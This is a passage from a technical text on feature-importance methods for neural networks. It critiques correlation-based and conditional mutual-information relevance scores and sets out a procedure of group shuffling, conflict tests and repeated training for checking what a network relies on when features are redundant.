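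For all four optimal networks compared earlier, A and B score 1 and C scores 0.926. The score uses only outputs on real examples, so it doesn't show that one of these networks ignores B and another ignores A. It also depends on how each feature is coded. If we swap the two values of A, its score falls from 1 to 0, so ranking features by score would put one of the most important features last. A ranking should use the score's distance from ½ instead.

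The same paper extends the ratio to groups by summing the products for all the members. The group {A, B} scores 1, as it should. But if B is coded the opposite way from A, the sums cancel and the group scores ½, as if it were unrelated to the output. The paper compares its rankings with those of other methods and with rankings computed from subsets of the data, but it deliberately omits tests that perturb the inputs, so it offers little evidence about which features a network relies on.

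A later definition has a more basic problem. In Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, the printed formula is

$$\mathrm{CIR}_i=\frac{n\left[(\bar x_i-m_i)^2+(\bar y-m_i)^2\right]}{\sum_j (x_{ji}-m_i)^2+\sum_j (y_j-m_i)^2},$$

where $\bar x_i$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the feature and the output over $n$ examples, and $m_i$ is halfway between them. Shuffling the feature's column leaves every term unchanged, so this formula can't measure how the feature and the output vary together. With the features coded as +1 or −1 and log-odds as the output, all the averages are zero, and A, B and C all score zero. The paper's set-up also allows $y$ to be either the true label or the model's prediction, so an analyst would have to specify which.

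#### Conditioning on similar features

The newest version replaces co-movement with mutual information. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, compare each feature with a small set of related features, its neighbourhood $\Phi(i)$. If $Q$ is the model's output, the score is

$$C_i = \frac{2U_i}{U_i+J_i}, \qquad U_i = I(Q;X_i\mid X_{\Phi(i)}), \qquad J_i = I(Q;X_i,X_{\Phi(i)}).$$

It runs from 0, when the feature adds nothing to its neighbourhood, to 1, when the neighbourhood alone contains no information about the output.

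If A's neighbourhood contains B and B's contains A, both score zero for every network, even one that depends entirely on A or B. C scores 0.623 if its neighbourhood is A. If only features with a correlation of at least 0.6 count as neighbours, as in the paper's default settings, C has no neighbours and automatically scores 1. Sengupta and colleagues exclude such cases from their comparisons. They also acknowledge that statistics alone can't identify the original among exact duplicates.

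The score doesn't measure how strongly a feature affects the output. With B deleted, A and C both score 0.623 when each is the other's neighbour, although A has a weight of 2.197 and C only 1.386. They score the same because each combination of A and C produces a different log-odds, so anyone who knows one feature can work out the other from the output, whatever its weight.

Near-copies can also hide a feature that the model uses. In an example from the paper, the output is $X_1 + 0.5X_3$ plus noise, and the model ignores $X_2$, a proxy for $X_1$. $X_2$ correctly scores zero given $X_1$. But the score of $X_1$ given $X_2$ is 0.91 when their correlation is 0.5, 0.13 when it is 0.98 and zero when it is 1, although the output depends on $X_1$ in the same way each time.

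Using the network's output as the target helps when redundant features sometimes disagree. Suppose B differs from A in 1% of examples and a network outputs A. Then A scores 0.15 given B, and B scores zero given A. For a network that outputs B, these values are reversed. A score based on the label would be the same for both networks. With 1,000 examples, however, the difference comes entirely from the roughly ten in which A and B disagree.

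#### How the conditional ratio performed

Sengupta and colleagues simulated household energy use with four features, then added up to 40 noisy copies of the most important one and measured how much the ranking of the original four changed. With ten or more copies, the ranking by plain mutual information changed by the equivalent of reversing about four of the six feature pairs, compared with one or two for the new ratio. With five copies, plain mutual information did better than the ratio because its ranking didn't change at all.

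This result is hard to interpret. Mutual information scores each feature separately, so adding copies can reorder the originals only if the model's outputs changed or the estimates were noisy. If the model was retrained with the copies as inputs, some of the "instability" may reflect a real change in which features it uses.

They also compared the ratio with other scores on simulated energy data, with these averages over ten runs:

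| Method | Core features among the top four | Credit given to proxies | Loss of accuracy as top features are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ratio (MCIR) | 83% | 1.3% | 0.660 |
| Leave-one-out | 78% | 0.9% | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out, weighted by region | 85% | 1.2% | 0.535 |
| Shapley effects (shares of output variance) | 38% | 66.1% | 0.680 |

Shapley effects gave two thirds of the credit to proxies, yet did as well as the conditional ratio when top features were removed, given standard deviations of about 0.12. A score can therefore identify features whose removal hurts predictions without identifying the features that generated the data.

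On a human-activity dataset with 561 sensor features, the conditional ratio's ranking had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.13 with those from SHAP, SAGE and a kernel-based dependence measure, but 0.83 with that from an older ratio from the same group. The older ratio doesn't condition on other features, so conditioning is probably not the main reason for the disagreement with SHAP and SAGE. Rankings also depended on the estimator. In the energy simulation, two ways of estimating the same ratio shared only about six of their top ten features.

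Sengupta and colleagues describe the results of the comparisons on real data as mixed. Most of the models they explain are based on decision trees. This evidence comes from the people who proposed the method, as is also true for disentangled importance and sample weighting.

### Checking the scores against a network

An analyst who can query the network can test what it relies on directly instead of inferring this from a corrected score. The following procedure uses relevance scores to decide what to test. Suppose we have 1,000 rows of A, B, C and Y, and a network with one weight per feature, trained by gradient descent.

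#### Scoring and grouping the features

The first step is to compute each feature's symmetrical uncertainty and its conditional score given all the other features, and to compare both with scores from shuffled data, as described earlier. With 1,000 rows, the symmetrical uncertainty of all three features is clearly above the shuffled scores. C's conditional score of 0.105 bits is also well above the shuffled average of about 0.001, while A and B have conditional scores of exactly zero.

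A feature with a high score alone but a conditional score near zero probably belongs to a redundant group. Sengupta and colleagues group features whose absolute correlation is at least 0.85, and repeat the analysis with other thresholds. Applying this rule puts A and B in one group and leaves C by itself. Scoring each group given the rest yields 0.358 bits for {A, B} and 0.105 for C. The score for {A, B} includes the information the two features share, which their individual conditional scores leave out.

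Correlation will miss some groups of redundant features. In Du and colleagues' example, one feature is the square of another and their correlation is zero, though symmetrical uncertainty would reveal the link. Checking features in pairs can also miss groups. If $X_3$ is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, then every pair is independent but any two determine the third. If a feature has a conditional score of zero and no obvious partner, the analyst should try to predict it from all the other features together.

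#### Shuffling whole groups

The next step is to shuffle each group across held-out examples, keeping its members' values together. As calculated earlier, shuffling {A, B} raises log loss by 0.906 bits and shuffling C raises it by 0.238 bits, no matter how the network divides its weight between A and B. The shuffled inputs are realistic in this case because A and B still match and every combination of A and C occurs in the data.

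We can now compare how the groups rank by reliance and by relevance. Here {A, B} ranks first on both. The sizes of the scores are not directly comparable, because shuffling a feature usually raises an optimal network's loss by more than the information the feature adds. With many groups, a rank correlation is a better summary than the differences between the scores.

#### Inputs on which members disagree

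Group results don't show which feature in the group the network uses. If the real data contains rows where the features disagree, those rows are the best place to start, because they need no artificial changes. Otherwise the analyst has to construct conflicts by changing one feature and holding everything else fixed, as in the experiments on simplicity bias.

Suppose we train our network three times. The weight on A starts 0.4 above the weight on B in the first run, 0.6 below it in the second and 0.1 above it in the third. Gradient descent preserves these differences between exact copies, so changing a feature from +1 to −1 lowers the log-odds by these amounts:

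| Training run | Change A only | Change B only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.80 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.80 | 4.39 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 4.39 |

The network relies equally on the group in every run, but the division between the group's members varies. In a nonlinear network, the separate effects need not add up to the joint one. For example, when A and B always match, a network that outputs the larger of the two makes the same predictions as one that outputs A. Changing either feature alone does nothing if both start at +1, but reverses the output if both start at −1. The test should therefore start from many different rows.

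#### Repeating the training

Repeated training shows whether a preference comes from the data and training method or from chance. If both orders of A and B were equally likely, the chance of ten runs all giving the same order would be about 1 in 500. Someone auditing a deployed network still needs to run the conflict test on that network, because other runs may have learned something different.

A relevance score can be stable between runs without being accurate. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reliability index of $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between explanations before and after a small change, such as retraining with a new seed. If one network has a weight of 2.197 on A and none on B, and another has these weights reversed, their marginal Shapley values are 3.11 apart when all features are +1. The index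 is then only 0.24, although both explanations are correct. Symmetrical uncertainty would get the maximum index of 1 because it doesn't depend on the network.

Sengupta and colleagues found that mutual information, a kernel-based dependence measure and their own conditional ratio were more reliable by this index than gradient and Shapley methods. These three measures could have scored better partly because they cannot detect real differences between networks. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness, and it is useful as one when the analyst has already confirmed that reliance did not change.

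### Reading the mismatches

#### High score, low reliance

If a feature has a high relevance score but the network relies on it little, measuring reliance on the feature's whole group can show why. If reliance on the group is high, the network is getting the same information from another member. For example, the network that outputs A gets this information from A and ignores B.

If the network relies little on the whole group, training a second network on that group alone can help show why. If the second network succeeds, as it would on Shah and colleagues' slab features, the original network did not use features it could have learned. If the second network fails, as it probably would on the ring task with hundreds of decoys, the more likely problem is the amount of data or the training method.

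If the original network ignores an apparently useful group of features but still matches the best loss that any model has achieved, it probably gets the same information from a feature outside the group. The analyst should look for that feature and add it to the group.

#### Low score, high reliance

If a feature has a low score on its own but a high conditional score, this suggests an interaction or a suppressor. If both scores are zero, the feature may still be useful in combination with other features and have a copy, like $F_1$ in the exclusive-or example. Scoring it together with small sets of other features, or scoring its whole group, can reveal this.

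If those scores are also low, the next step is to recompute them on the training data. A high score there suggests a shortcut that no longer works, like the watermark in Clark and colleagues' study. If the feature is uninformative in both datasets, the network may have memorized accidental patterns. In that case, shuffling the feature would raise the loss on the training examples but tend to lower it on new ones.

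Unrealistic inputs may also inflate the reliance estimate, as Hooker and Mentch found for correlated features. If the effect largely disappears when the analyst shuffles the correlated features together, it came from inputs where their values conflict.

#### Reliance that changes between runs

When reliance on individual members varies between runs but reliance on the group doesn't, as in the three runs above, redundancy is the likely explanation. An analyst should then report reliance on the group and, for a deployed network, how that network divides its reliance among the members. If reliance on the group also varies, the cause may be too little data, unstable training or a feature outside the group that is redundant with its members.

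If the network consistently relies on one member of a redundant group, this suggests that member is easier to use, perhaps because it has a larger scale or a simpler relationship to the label. The analyst can test the effect of scale by standardizing the features and retraining. To test whether one relationship is simpler, the analyst can train on each member separately and compare how many examples the network needs, as Marty and colleagues did.

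### Conflicts that never happen and groups that are hard to define

Which copy of a feature a network uses matters mainly when the copies can differ. If a program always computes a Fahrenheit column from a Celsius column, a conflict test still describes the network's function but has little bearing on its normal use.

The result can also depend on the size of the conflict. A network might follow Celsius when the two columns differ by one degree and Fahrenheit when they differ by 20, because training never determined how it should respond in either case. It might also respond to the disagreement itself. Testing conflicts of several sizes can reveal such behavior, but if it occurs, no single number describes how much the network relies on each column.

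The groups also depend on the correlation threshold the analyst chooses. A threshold of 0.4 would put C in the same group as A and B, and shuffling the group would no longer show that C matters less. A threshold of 0.995 would separate A from a copy that differs in 1% of examples, and shuffling each alone would again hide the network's reliance on the information they share. Features can also form a chain in which each closely resembles the next but the first and last are nearly unrelated. Any division into separate groups then either splits similar features or groups unrelated ones.

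Redundant features are even harder to group in images and text. In photographs, the pixels that carry the same information change from one picture to the next. In a film review, "superb", a five-star rating and a sarcastic remark might all be redundant, but no list of synonyms would include the remark. An analyst can label such features by hand and edit them, but removing a word or an object may also change the grammar, the background or the lighting. Using a network's internal units as the features avoids the labelling. Sengupta and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, an image network, but a score for an internal unit doesn't identify the part of the picture that activates it.
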